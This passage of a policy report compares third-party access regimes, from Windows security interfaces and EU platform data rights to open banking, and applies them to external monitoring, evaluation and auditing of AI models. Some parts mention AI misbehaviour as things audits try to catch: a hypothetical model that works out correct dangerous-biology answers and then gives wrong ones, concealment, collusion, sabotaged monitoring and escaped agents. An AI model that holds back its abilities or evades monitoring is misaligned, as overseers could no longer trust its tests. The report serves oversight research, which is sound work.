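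Neither company sued. Microsoft released interfaces that let both companies replace its security alerts with their own, according to *Microsoft opens Vista code to security firms*, a news report reposted on Geeks to Go. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, thought this would satisfy a 2004 European antitrust decision against Microsoft.

The European Commission was still investigating how well other companies' products could work with Windows. To settle its concerns, Microsoft (2009) published an undertaking on 16 December of that year. Most of it is about office documents, web browsers and servers, but one paragraph covers security software:

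- Microsoft must document the Windows interfaces that its own security products use, and let other companies' security products use them too.
- It must do this as soon as it gives outsiders the first reasonably stable test version of the software.
- If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft may limit it to security vendors, but must license it to them free of royalties and on fair terms.

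The undertaking doesn't mention the kernel. If Microsoft's antivirus program used a kernel interface to find out which programs were starting, Sophos could use the same interface. If Microsoft moved its program to an interface in user mode, it would only have to offer Sophos that one. If Sophos invented a kind of monitoring that Microsoft's products didn't do, the undertaking wouldn't entitle it to a new interface.

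The promise was also weaker than a law. Agence Europe's *Commission and Microsoft put end to Internet Explorer saga* called it voluntary, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Commission had accepted it only informally. But Microsoft made it under the threat of an antitrust case, and said when proposing it that October that it was responding to feedback from security vendors (Microsoft, 2009). The promise is therefore a borderline example of an interoperability mandate.

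Windows has since come under a binding rule as well, the Digital Markets Act's equal-treatment rule. It applies because the Commission designated Microsoft as a gatekeeper for Windows in September 2023, as Microsoft notes in a compliance report.

### Kaspersky and the problem of updates

A security company can have the right interfaces and still lose customers if the platform's owner changes the platform without enough warning. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, complained to Russia's competition authority in 2016, and to the European Commission and the German authority in June 2017. It said that Windows 10 updates disabled security software flagged as incompatible, and that outside companies had only a week to prepare for each update. Kaspersky's customers could then end up with Microsoft's Defender without choosing it.

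The Russian authority issued Microsoft a warning. *Microsoft Dodges Antitrust Threat With Windows 10 Antivirus Tweaks* (Meyer, 2017) reported that Microsoft and Kaspersky settled the dispute in August 2017. Microsoft agreed to give antivirus companies more time with the final version of each major update and more certainty about its release date. It also let them show customers their own renewal notices, which Kaspersky said Microsoft had blocked. Kaspersky then withdrew its complaints in Brussels and Berlin.

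An AI monitor could easily have the same problem. Developers update coding agents often, and a small change to a hook might stop a monitor from working the day an update is released. A rule that guaranteed the hook but didn't require advance notice of changes would leave the monitor's customers unprotected while its maker wrote a fix.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out an update for Falcon, its main product for detecting attacks on computers. The update included a faulty file. When Falcon's kernel driver loaded the file, a memory error crashed Windows. Many computers restarted automatically, loaded the same file and crashed again.

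The fault hit about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access*. Airlines, banks and hospitals had to stop work, and CIO Dive put the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. Tony Anscombe of ESET, a Slovak security company, said the damage would probably have been very different if the Falcon process had been running in user mode.

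CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage by releasing the update in stages. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, the fault would have hit about 85,000 machines. Watkiss says Sophos releases its software gradually and can switch off a new feature for one customer or for everyone.

The outage is the best evidence for critics who worry about the security risks of open access. CrowdStrike wasn't malicious, and Microsoft already had signing and testing requirements for drivers. But Falcon had to block programs as well as observe them, so its driver needed deep access to Windows. An AI monitor that can stop an agent's actions might likewise halt thousands of companies' agents at once if its maker sent out a bad update.

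### Did the undertaking stop Microsoft from closing the kernel?

A Microsoft spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the 2009 agreement had prevented the company from locking down Windows more tightly. TechRadar's *Microsoft blames EU rules for its inability to lock down Windows* contrasted Microsoft with Apple, which had made no such agreement and has kept developers out of its kernel since 2020.

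The undertaking's text doesn't support the claim very well. It required Microsoft to treat other security companies the same as itself, and Microsoft could have done that by moving all security products, including its own, out of the kernel. Microsoft could also have ended the undertaking at any time from December 2019 with a year's notice. The undertaking did prevent Microsoft from removing other companies' kernel access while keeping it for its own products.

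Apple's experience suggests that closing the kernel to all security vendors equally can work. According to Watkiss, Apple introduced new security interfaces a year before making them compulsory, then removed every security vendor from the kernel in the next major version of macOS. Sophos spent the year rewriting its product while its customers kept using the old version. Unlike Microsoft, Apple doesn't sell a security product that competes with Sophos's, so it had less reason to give outsiders a poor substitute for kernel access.

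Microsoft has a reasonable point about the difficulty. In 2024 Sophos's file drivers recorded details that no Windows interface provided. Watkiss listed eight kinds of interface that could reduce the need for drivers, including ones for file access, network traffic and protection against tampering. Microsoft would have had to build many of these before it could close the kernel without weakening its customers' security. The undertaking didn't forbid that work, though it would have been a big engineering job.

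### Moving security tools out of the kernel

In September 2024 Microsoft invited security companies and government officials to discuss how to prevent another outage. It later started the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which includes new interfaces for running security tools in user mode. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes the work as a collaboration with members of its vendor programme. CIO Dive reported that about a dozen of the roughly 100 members were working closely with Microsoft on the kernel changes. They had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

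Microsoft released the new interfaces, called the Windows endpoint security platform, on 17 November 2026. They let a security product monitor and block activity involving files, programs and the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings). If a security product causes trouble during startup, Windows can try to restore the system. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) doesn't mention network traffic among the areas the first version covers, although two of Sophos's five drivers handle it.

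Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan to follow in the first half of 2027. Microsoft expects to have only a preview version of Defender on the platform in the first quarter of 2027, so it isn't giving its own product a head start.

The companies aren't leaving the kernel completely. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) calls the change partial, and CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel protection. ESET insisted in 2024 that kernel access remain an option. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would remain one (CRN, *Microsoft Says It Is ‘Committed To Ensuring A Level Playing Field’*), but did not answer when CRN asked whether the new platform would change that policy.

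Cimpanu adds that Microsoft involved rivals in the design so that nobody could accuse it of favouring Defender. This is better than presenting them with a finished interface, because rivals know what their own products need. The outcome also helps answer the objection that a mandate freezes old technology. The 2009 undertaking tied access to whatever Microsoft's own products used rather than to a particular interface, so Microsoft could modernise Windows without breaking its promise.

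Some critics doubt Microsoft's motives. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted by BornCity, argues that most vendors' software already decides in user mode what is malicious and keeps only a few parts in the kernel. In his view, CrowdStrike was the exception, and Microsoft is using one company's mistake to suggest that all outside security software is dangerous. Sophos's design fits his account, since its driver collects events and a separate program makes many of the decisions. But Sophos still needs drivers, so better interfaces would help other companies as well as CrowdStrike.

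Microsoft has also gained more control over who may take part in its vendor programme. It now requires members to release updates gradually, monitor them for problems and test their emergency procedures. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that a company that doesn't meet these requirements can't be a partner and doesn't get access.

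The requirements are sensible after the 2024 outage, and several vendors have publicly endorsed them. But those vendors depend on Microsoft's cooperation, so their endorsements are weak evidence that the system is fair. Windows also lacks the kind of independent certifier that Zhang and Xu recommended.

### A large market in which Microsoft leads

Companies that secure computers and other devices have far more revenue than the building-model checkers. Customers spent $8.6 billion on modern endpoint security (software that protects individual devices) in the year to June 2022, according to IDC's *Endpoint Security Market Shares 2022*. CrowdStrike had 17.7%, or about $1.5 billion, and Microsoft had 16.4%. IDC figures in CRN show that Microsoft was well ahead by 2024.

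| Company | Share of revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 28.6% |
| CrowdStrike | 16.8% |
| Broadcom | 6.0% |
| Trellix | 5.9% |
| Sophos | 5.0% |
| All others | 37.7% |

Companies other than Microsoft still earned more than 70% of the revenue. IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes the market as fragmented, with no dominant vendor, because different kinds of customers need different things, but it also reports a trend towards consolidation. MarketsandMarkets' *Endpoint Security Market worth $28.06 billion by 2031* (2026) puts spending on endpoint security at $17.76 billion in 2026, though it may count different products.

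Microsoft's rivals have so far increased their combined sales even as Microsoft has gained market share. Its share rose from 25.8% to 28.6% in 2024, and Microsoft reported that its revenue in this market grew by 28.2%. These figures imply that the whole market grew by about 16% and the other companies' combined revenue by about 11%, though some of those companies may have shrunk.

The figures show that a platform's owner can give away a basic security product without destroying the market for better ones. Windows includes Defender Antivirus at no extra cost, and Defender turns off when the customer installs a registered alternative. Microsoft charges for its more advanced security products, as its competitors do. The figures cover more than Windows computers, so they don't measure dependence on Microsoft exactly.

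Several of the older companies have changed hands, but Microsoft didn't buy them. Broadcom now owns Symantec's business-security division, and McAfee's became part of Trellix. Both are still independent of Microsoft nearly twenty years after Symantec and McAfee complained about Vista.

### The email logs that cost extra

Windows runs on the customer's own computer, where the customer can install another company's security monitoring software. Microsoft's online email service runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers and outside security companies see only the records that Microsoft gives them. Outside monitors of closed AI models likewise see only the records that the developer gives them.

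In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at the US State Department, the Commerce Department and other organisations. State Department staff noticed the intrusion that June in logs that recorded when someone opened a message. Microsoft supplied those logs only to customers who paid for a premium plan, so an agency on a cheaper plan couldn't have found the intrusion in the same way, even though Microsoft could record the activity.

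Officials and security experts criticised Microsoft for charging extra for evidence that its own service had been broken into. In July 2023, after discussions with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Microsoft agreed to give more customers detailed logs at no extra cost. It later extended the standard period for keeping them from 90 to 180 days.

This change happened without an interoperability mandate. The US government was an important customer that had just suffered a serious breach, which gave it a lot of bargaining power. The case therefore supports the customers-first view, but it also shows a weakness, because customers didn't get the logs as standard until after the attack had made the need for them obvious. A law that gave AI customers a right to logs would need to set a price limit and a minimum storage period, or a developer could comply while making the useful records too expensive.

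### What kept the security companies in business

Paying customers did the most to create the industry. McAfee and Symantec were already large companies before the 2009 undertaking, because businesses and households lose money when malware infects their computers. Those customers paid for better protection even when Windows included a free product. Their payments also gave the security companies enough income to survive disputes with Microsoft and, in CrowdStrike's case, an enormous outage that it caused.

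Equal access probably helped those companies keep their customers once Microsoft became a serious competitor. They couldn't have sold a working product if Microsoft had reserved the necessary interfaces for Defender. In 2006, 2009 and 2017, Microsoft made concessions after security companies complained and while competition authorities were paying attention. Without that pressure Microsoft might have offered less, but it also had a reason to cooperate, since good security software makes Windows more attractive. There is no comparable version of Windows without the undertaking, so the size of its effect is unknown.

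The vendors therefore needed customers and access, but not access to the kernel in particular. When Apple closed its kernel, Sophos was able to adapt because Apple supplied other interfaces and gave a year's notice. An AI monitor would benefit more from a right to the same information the developer's own monitor receives, with time to adapt to changes, than from a permanent right to one interface.

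Watcher has customers like Sophos's, since companies that use coding agents can lose files or money when an agent misbehaves. So it might do well under a rule like the 2009 undertaking. An evaluator that tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon has no such natural customer. Equal access would make its tests easier to run but wouldn't provide the money for them.

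## Social media, advertising and banking: when a legal right to data yields usable data

Microsoft's customers got detailed email logs as standard only after Microsoft agreed to supply them. Social media companies, advertising platforms and banks also hold data on their own servers, but governments have given some outsiders a legal right to it. In the EU, researchers can demand data from large social media platforms, and advertisers can demand it from the biggest advertising platforms. Bank customers in several countries can have their account data sent to other firms. Some of these rights have been much less useful in practice than the laws suggested.

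### Research tools that depended on goodwill

For years, researchers studied social media mainly with tools that the platforms chose to offer. Twitter let academics download 10 million posts a month through a free API. Thousands of civil society groups followed public posts with CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Meta had bought. Twitter (now X) withdrew its free access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

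X told academics to use its commercial API instead. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out what that cost.

| Access | Price per month | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's academic programme, until spring 2023 | Free | 10 million |
| X Free | Free | None |
| X Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| X Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| X Enterprise | From $42,000 | More than Pro |

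People publish several hundred million posts on X every day, so 10,000 a month is too few for most studies. The $69,000 that paid for the road tests of Volkswagen's diesels would have bought less than two months of Enterprise access. According to a survey the Commission cites, more than 100 research projects stopped between April and November 2023, and the Commission considers that a low estimate. Researchers who later regained access couldn't recover all the data they had missed, because hateful posts and fake accounts often disappear within weeks.

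### Two routes to the data

The EU's Digital Services Act replaced some of this goodwill with a legal duty. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 40(12) covers public data, meaning anything a user can see on the platform. Researchers apply to the platform itself, which must supply the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. They must disclose their funding, keep the data secure and be independent of commercial interests. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. The duty has applied to X since 28 August 2023.

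Article 40(4) covers internal data, which might include the results of experiments a platform runs on its users. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, decides. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports the conditions that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute, listed in a conference talk. Applicants need an academic affiliation, a data management plan and a privacy assessment, and must meet certain security standards. They must apply separately for each platform and can't request data that is publicly available elsewhere.

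They also have to ask for data without knowing exactly what exists. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller found the catalogues superficial.

The European Commission published the detailed rules for this route in July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025), and they came into force on 29 October 2025 (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They still hadn't approved any by mid-September, when Weller spoke.

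The condition about commercial interests keeps marketing companies from posing as researchers, but it probably also excludes companies that sell audits. Article 40 could therefore work as intended and still produce no independent auditing business. A similar condition in an AI law might shut out Apollo Research, which sells its Watcher monitor.

### How X handled the requests

For the first ten weeks, X had no defined process for assessing requests. It later said researchers could have emailed a particular address, but it hadn't told them about it. X published an application form on 9 November 2023 and received 143 applications by the end of the year. It approved none of them before 26 January 2024, and by 8 May it had given access to only 12 researchers.

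Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that X's acceptance rate at that point was 4.7%. If that rate covers all applications, there were about 255. Only three employees, working part-time on the task, reviewed them. X sometimes took more than a month to reply to researchers but required them to answer its questions within two weeks.

Many of the rejections were based on the word "solely" in the Act, which says researchers must use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. Marsh and Seiling imagine an American studying attempts to manipulate elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that the researcher was outside Europe, that the study was about people misusing X rather than X's own design, and that some of the posts had nothing to do with the EU. The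 Commission rejected all three. In its view, "solely" limits what researchers do with the data, and a study can include other countries if that helps explain a risk in the EU.

A platform that decides which researchers get access to its data can also influence what they study. One successful applicant told the Commission that they had designed their proposal to be "impossible for X to reject". X still asked three times for confirmation that the study would cover only misinformation about elections.

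The 12 successful researchers typically received the Pro tier for only about six months, with a tenth of the posts that Twitter had once given academics. One asked for access until September 2026 and got it until June 2024.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access. It upheld every main complaint about access except the one about duration. It also decided that X couldn't use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public posts automatically without the API). X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the decision is addressed to, has asked an EU court to annul it (EUR-Lex, *Case T-120/26*, 2026).

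X has since promised free access, faster screening and new terms on scraping, with an outside audit of the changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X six months from July 2026 to carry them out, a deadline nearly three and a half years after the duty began. A board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient, largely because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying what X had to do.

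X may be an unusually bad case. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin helps run a tracker where researchers can choose to report their applications. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) found that X rejected about three quarters of the applications in the tracker, while TikTok approved about three quarters. These shares are rough because reporting is voluntary, but the gap is large for two companies under the same law.

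### What approved researchers still can't see

Getting access doesn't guarantee good data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test of Meta's and TikTok's research tools, which they consider the most mature. They set up test accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed sent to those accounts, along with each post's hidden data. Then they requested the same posts through the research tools.

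| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the tool couldn't supply | 49.35%, because the accounts had too few followers | 17.7% to 23.3%, which became inaccessible within weeks |
| Data fields supplied for each post | 100 of 236 | 32 of 186 |

Instagram's tool supplied about half the posts and 42% of the fields for each, so researchers could get roughly 21% of the data Instagram had sent to users' devices. This measure is crude, since many of the missing fields may be trivial.

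But the gaps aren't random. TikTok posts often became inaccessible because they had broken its rules, and the rate of loss was roughly twice as high for political content. Suppose TikTok shows people 100 posts, 20 of them harmful, and later removes 20 posts, 15 of them harmful. A researcher who collects the data after the removals finds 5 harmful posts among the remaining 80, or about 6%, although 20% of the posts people were shown were harmful.

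The missing fields included labels showing that a platform had moderated a post, reduced its reach or marked it as AI-generated. Researchers could therefore see how people used a platform but learn much less about how it treated their posts. Meta also limited researchers to 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It made a set of commitments from Meta binding on 30 November 2026, but *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes only changes to how users report posts and challenge moderation decisions.

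Bekavac and Palmieri could find the gaps only because they had collected their own sample, much as the West Virginia engineers had taken their own exhaust measurements. The ruling on scraping is valuable because it helps researchers collect such samples. X's new terms won't prohibit eligible researchers from scraping, but X could still try to use technical measures to block them.

An AI auditor could use the same method by holding a few hundred conversations with a model through ordinary accounts, then requesting the developer's logs for those accounts and looking for missing sessions or fields. A developer that didn't know which accounts belonged to the auditor would find it hard to pick out their logs and clean them up.

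### Advertisers as customers for verification

Advertisers have a more direct reason than academics to check a platform's figures, because they pay for the advertising. In 2016 Facebook admitted it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had divided total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, instead of the number who started the video.

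Suppose 10 people start a video, and 4 watch for 30 seconds while the other 6 leave after 2. The total is 132 seconds, so the true average is 13.2 seconds. Facebook's method divides 132 by 4 and gives 33 seconds. An advertiser can find the mistake by redoing the calculation from a record of each viewing, but not from the average alone.

Article 6(8) of the Digital Markets Act gives advertisers a right to the data they need to independently verify a gatekeeper's advertising, including "non-aggregated data". An advertiser can authorise a commercial verification firm to use the data, whereas Article 40 of the Digital Services Act excludes auditors who work for profit. This makes Article 6(8) a better model for an AI auditing market, in which a company that uses an AI system could authorise a monitoring firm to collect the data. However, the article doesn't list the fields a gatekeeper must supply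 or set a deadline, so a gatekeeper has some room to supply data late or leave some out.

The ad verification business predates the legal right to data. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two of the best-known firms, run checks such as whether an ad appeared on screen and whether the viewer was a person or a bot. Both listed on American stock exchanges in 2021, before the Digital Markets Act became law. They had customers because advertisers didn't want to pay for ads that nobody saw. This supports the customers-first view, though a legal right could still protect such firms from a platform that cuts off their data.

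The Digital Services Act separately requires large platforms to publish a searchable archive of their ads. In its December 2025 decision, the European Commission found that X had broken this rule too. It objected that outsiders couldn't search X's archive properly, rely on it or get the data through an API. X has since promised better search, faster responses, an API and more information about the ads.

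### Bank data, with and without a price

Banking is a more encouraging example. Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to build common APIs, which opened in January 2018. With a customer's permission, an authorised firm can read the customer's transactions or start a payment without paying the bank for access. The banks also had to fund a separate body to write the technical standards and help firms use them. This body publishes the availability and response times of each bank's API, so a bank can't easily hide poor performance.

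In Britain, well over a hundred outside firms obtained authorisation to use bank account data. They include budgeting apps, accounting services and lenders that check whether an applicant can afford a loan. These firms mostly examine the customer's finances rather than the bank's conduct, so their success is better evidence of how to make data access work than of how to create inspectors of banks.

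The EU introduced a similar right in the same period but didn't require banks to use one common API. Firms therefore had to deal with many versions, and companies such as Sweden's Tink, which Visa bought in 2022, sold a single connection to hundreds of banks. A missing standard can create a business for such intermediaries, but other firms then have to pay them or build their own connections.

In the United States, data companies grew without a working mandate. Plaid and its competitors asked people for their bank passwords, logged in as them and copied the data. This was insecure, but millions of people wanted the apps that depended on it. A 2010 law had given consumers a right to their financial records without settling the details. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued rules that prohibited banks from charging for access, and banks sued almost immediately.

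The Bureau decided in 2025 to reconsider its rules, including the ban on fees. That October, a federal court in Kentucky stopped it from enforcing them while it did so. JPMorgan Chase had already told data companies it intended to charge them, and reached a paid agreement with Plaid in September.

Banks argue that secure interfaces cost money and that data companies profit from them. That is a fair case for recovering costs, but a bank that competes with an app also has a reason to charge more. Suppose an app checks each customer's account four times a day and earns $1 per customer per month. A fee of one cent per check would cost the app about $1.20 per customer per month, more than it earns. The app then can't afford to retrieve the data, even though the customer still has a legal right to it.

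Access fees can also be a barrier for AI auditors, since a thorough test can take many thousands of queries. A developer could grant everyone access and still deter most auditors by charging its full commercial rate.

### Terms that make access usable

| Term | What went wrong | What a better rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| Price | X charged $5,000 a month for 1 million posts | Free access, or a fee limited to the cost of providing it |
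| Data quality | Research tools left out posts and moderation labels | A stated list of fields, with checks against outside samples |
| Eligibility | X rejected researchers for reasons the law didn't allow | Clear criteria, and a decision by someone other than the platform |
| Deadlines | Applicants waited months for an answer | A fixed number of days to decide and then to deliver |
| Enforcement | X's fine came more than two years after its duty began | Penalties that grow for as long as access is missing |

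The price of data access did the most immediate damage at X, stopping projects within months. Incomplete data may be worse in the long run because, unlike an unaffordable price, it can go unnoticed and lead researchers to publish wrong findings.

Letting a regulator instead of the platform decide who gets data helps only if the regulator is quick. Raji wanted a regulator to arrange access for AI auditors, and Article 40(4) already works roughly that way for social media. It protects applicants from a hostile platform, but more than ten months after the rules took effect, regulators hadn't approved anyone. This may improve, since the first applications to any new system are likely to be the slowest. An AI auditor that had to wait ten months would often be testing a model its developer had already replaced.

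Article 40 will soon apply to an AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large online search engine. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that OpenAI must meet the extra duties by the end of December 2026. Researchers will then have a right to some of OpenAI's data, which partly fills the gap that Hartmann and colleagues found in the EU's AI Act. The public-data route will probably be of limited use because most conversations with ChatGPT are private. The internal-data route could be much more useful, for example for finding out how often ChatGPT gives people false information about an election. But a right to data may not let researchers run their own tests on the model.

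## Model access: what outside evaluators can test at each level

Outside evaluators need to use an AI model to test it, and some tests also require seeing inside it. Access can be black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some of the model's internal workings too) or white-box (all of them). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) broadens the definition of access to include information about how the developer built and tested the model, and enough time to use both the model and the information.

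### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary users | Whether the model can't do something or only refuses to |
| Interface with safeguards removed | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | How often the safeguards would fail |
| Full reasoning text | Whether a poor answer came from ignorance, refusal or holding back | Whether the text matches the process that produced the answer |
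| Fine-tuning | What the model could do after further training | Whether it already had the ability |
| Activations and weights | Whether the model has hidden behaviours that its answers don't reveal | What many of the internal patterns mean |
| Company documents and staff | Whether the developer tested the model properly and follows its own rules | Whether the records are complete |

Public access gives fairly weak evidence even about the public product. Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot 300 dangerous questions and never gets a harmful answer. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1%. At that rate, 100,000 such questions might produce 1,000 harmful answers. The rule applies only if the evaluator's questions are a random sample of what people ask, but someone who wants a harmful answer will keep trying. The evaluator also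 can't start until the developer releases the model.

Before release, a developer can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model that it hasn't trained to refuse requests, and can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. To measure how much the safeguards help, evaluators also need the protected version for comparison.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The full text may show that a model had the right answer and withheld it. But written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, so alarming text is stronger evidence of a problem than harmless-looking text is of safety.

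Fine-tuning lets the evaluator train the model further on examples they choose. It can reveal abilities that questions alone don't, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. This is particularly useful when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights.

Even partial access to a model's internals can greatly reduce the number of questions an evaluator needs to ask. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the developer reveals the probability the model gives to each possible next word, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, were crucial in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection test. Charnock and colleagues cite other research in which tests using a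 model's internals found dangerous abilities that questioning the model had missed.

No test of a model can show whether its developer reported all of its own test results. Evaluators need documents and interviews to check that. After METR tested one OpenAI model, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results. The confirmation was useful, but it was still the company's statement about its own tests.

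### Checking a claim about dangerous biology

Suppose a developer claims that "this model does not help with dangerous biology". An evaluator has 200 test questions on the subject, and human specialists get 100 of them right on average. The figures in this example are invented.

With public access, the evaluator finds that the model refuses 190 questions and answers the other 10 wrongly. The claim looks true of the product, at least for these questions. But the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has safeguards that keep it from giving correct answers.

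The developer then removes the safeguards and shows the full reasoning text. The model now answers every question and gets 40 right, well below the specialists, but its reasoning shows that it worked out the correct answers to another 50 and then gave wrong ones. It can therefore work out at least 90 correct answers, nearly as many as a specialist, so the developer's claim depends on the safeguards.

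Finally, the evaluator can fine-tune the model and read the developer's files. After fine-tuning, the model gets 130 questions right. The files show that the developer tried to filter dangerous biology out of the training data but that some got through, which suggests that the model had learned some of this before the evaluator trained it. They also show that the developer ran its own tests only with the safeguards on.

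The evaluator can now make a more accurate claim, that the product answered none of these questions correctly, but the underlying model has specialist knowledge, and anyone able to retrain it could extract more of that knowledge. The developer would then have a strong reason to guard the weights and restrict fine-tuning. Deeper access can also strengthen the case that a model lacks such knowledge. If the model had answered only 10 questions correctly after fine-tuning, the original claim would be much more believable than it was after the public test.

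Even the deepest of these tests measures only what a model knows, and a person who gets good answers from it may still fail in a laboratory. To find out whether a model makes real harm easier, evaluators also have to study what people can do with its help.

### From testing a model to auditing a company

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit more broadly than a model test. In an audit, outside experts use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best systems.

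The paper focuses on the whole company because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a riskier version that only its staff use. It may change a filter or connect a new tool after the evaluator leaves. It may also protect its public interface well but store the weights insecurely, and a thief who took them could run the model without any safeguards.

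The paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident an auditor can be in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. In a level 3 audit, the auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Access and time | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with filters on and off; some documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
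| 2: moderate | Months; some internals; samples of training logs; interviews across the company | The developer's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to every model; continuous monitoring | The developer has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion |
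| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams; hardware checks and surprise inspections | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

By the paper's loose estimates, a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it projected that level 2 would become practical by the middle of the year if the field invested in standard methods and ways to protect developers' secrets.

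It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI among the first level 1 audits. The six-day outside investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents was too short and had too little model access to meet level 1.

The paper also lists gaps in outside assessments at the end of 2025. Evaluators mostly tested models and paid little attention to how companies managed risk. They usually tested once, and developers often updated their systems without inviting them back. Contracts were confidential and varied each time. Published reports often left out the methods, and some didn't name the evaluators, so other developers couldn't easily find and hire them.

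These criticisms are persuasive, but the levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown how many more faults a level 2 audit finds than a level 1 audit. Each level also combines deeper access with more time and staff, so even a successful trial might not show which of these made the difference.

### Security risks and how to reduce them

Developers have a serious reason to limit access, since a leaked model could give rivals or criminals a system that was very expensive to build. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) tries to identify which risks each kind of access creates. The paper was written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three online workshops between October and December 2025. It draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI developers, some of whom also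 reviewed drafts. Google funded the work, which covers only closed models.

The paper lists seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of the developer's methods;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing of its safety controls;
- accidental leaks;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after the work has ended.

It treats real-world misuse, such as a cyberattack, as a possible result of the other risks. It then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk and separately lists safeguards for the risks. The following matches combine the ratings with the list.

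| Kind of access | Risks with a high rating | Safeguards for those risks |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Bypassing of safety controls | Limited test periods; agreed procedures for disclosing flaws |
| Reading weights and activations | Theft; accidental leaks | Secure hardware that blocks copying; session logs; staff screening and training |
| Changing weights | Tampering; bypassing of safety controls; misuse; continued access | Isolated fine-tuning; vetting; credentials that expire automatically |
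| Seeing training data | Reconstruction of methods; accidental leaks | Need-to-know approval; software that stops data from leaving |
| Using the computing infrastructure | Stolen login details; continued access | Hardware security keys; automatic expiry |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's weights the riskiest kind of access, but their list of safeguards has no separate entry for tampering. They list isolated fine-tuning as a protection against bypassing safety controls. It would also help against tampering if the evaluator works on a copy and the developer deletes it afterwards.

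Black-box access also carries some risk, because a rival can copy part of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this in 2025. But any customer with an account could attempt it, so giving an evaluator ordinary black-box access adds little risk.

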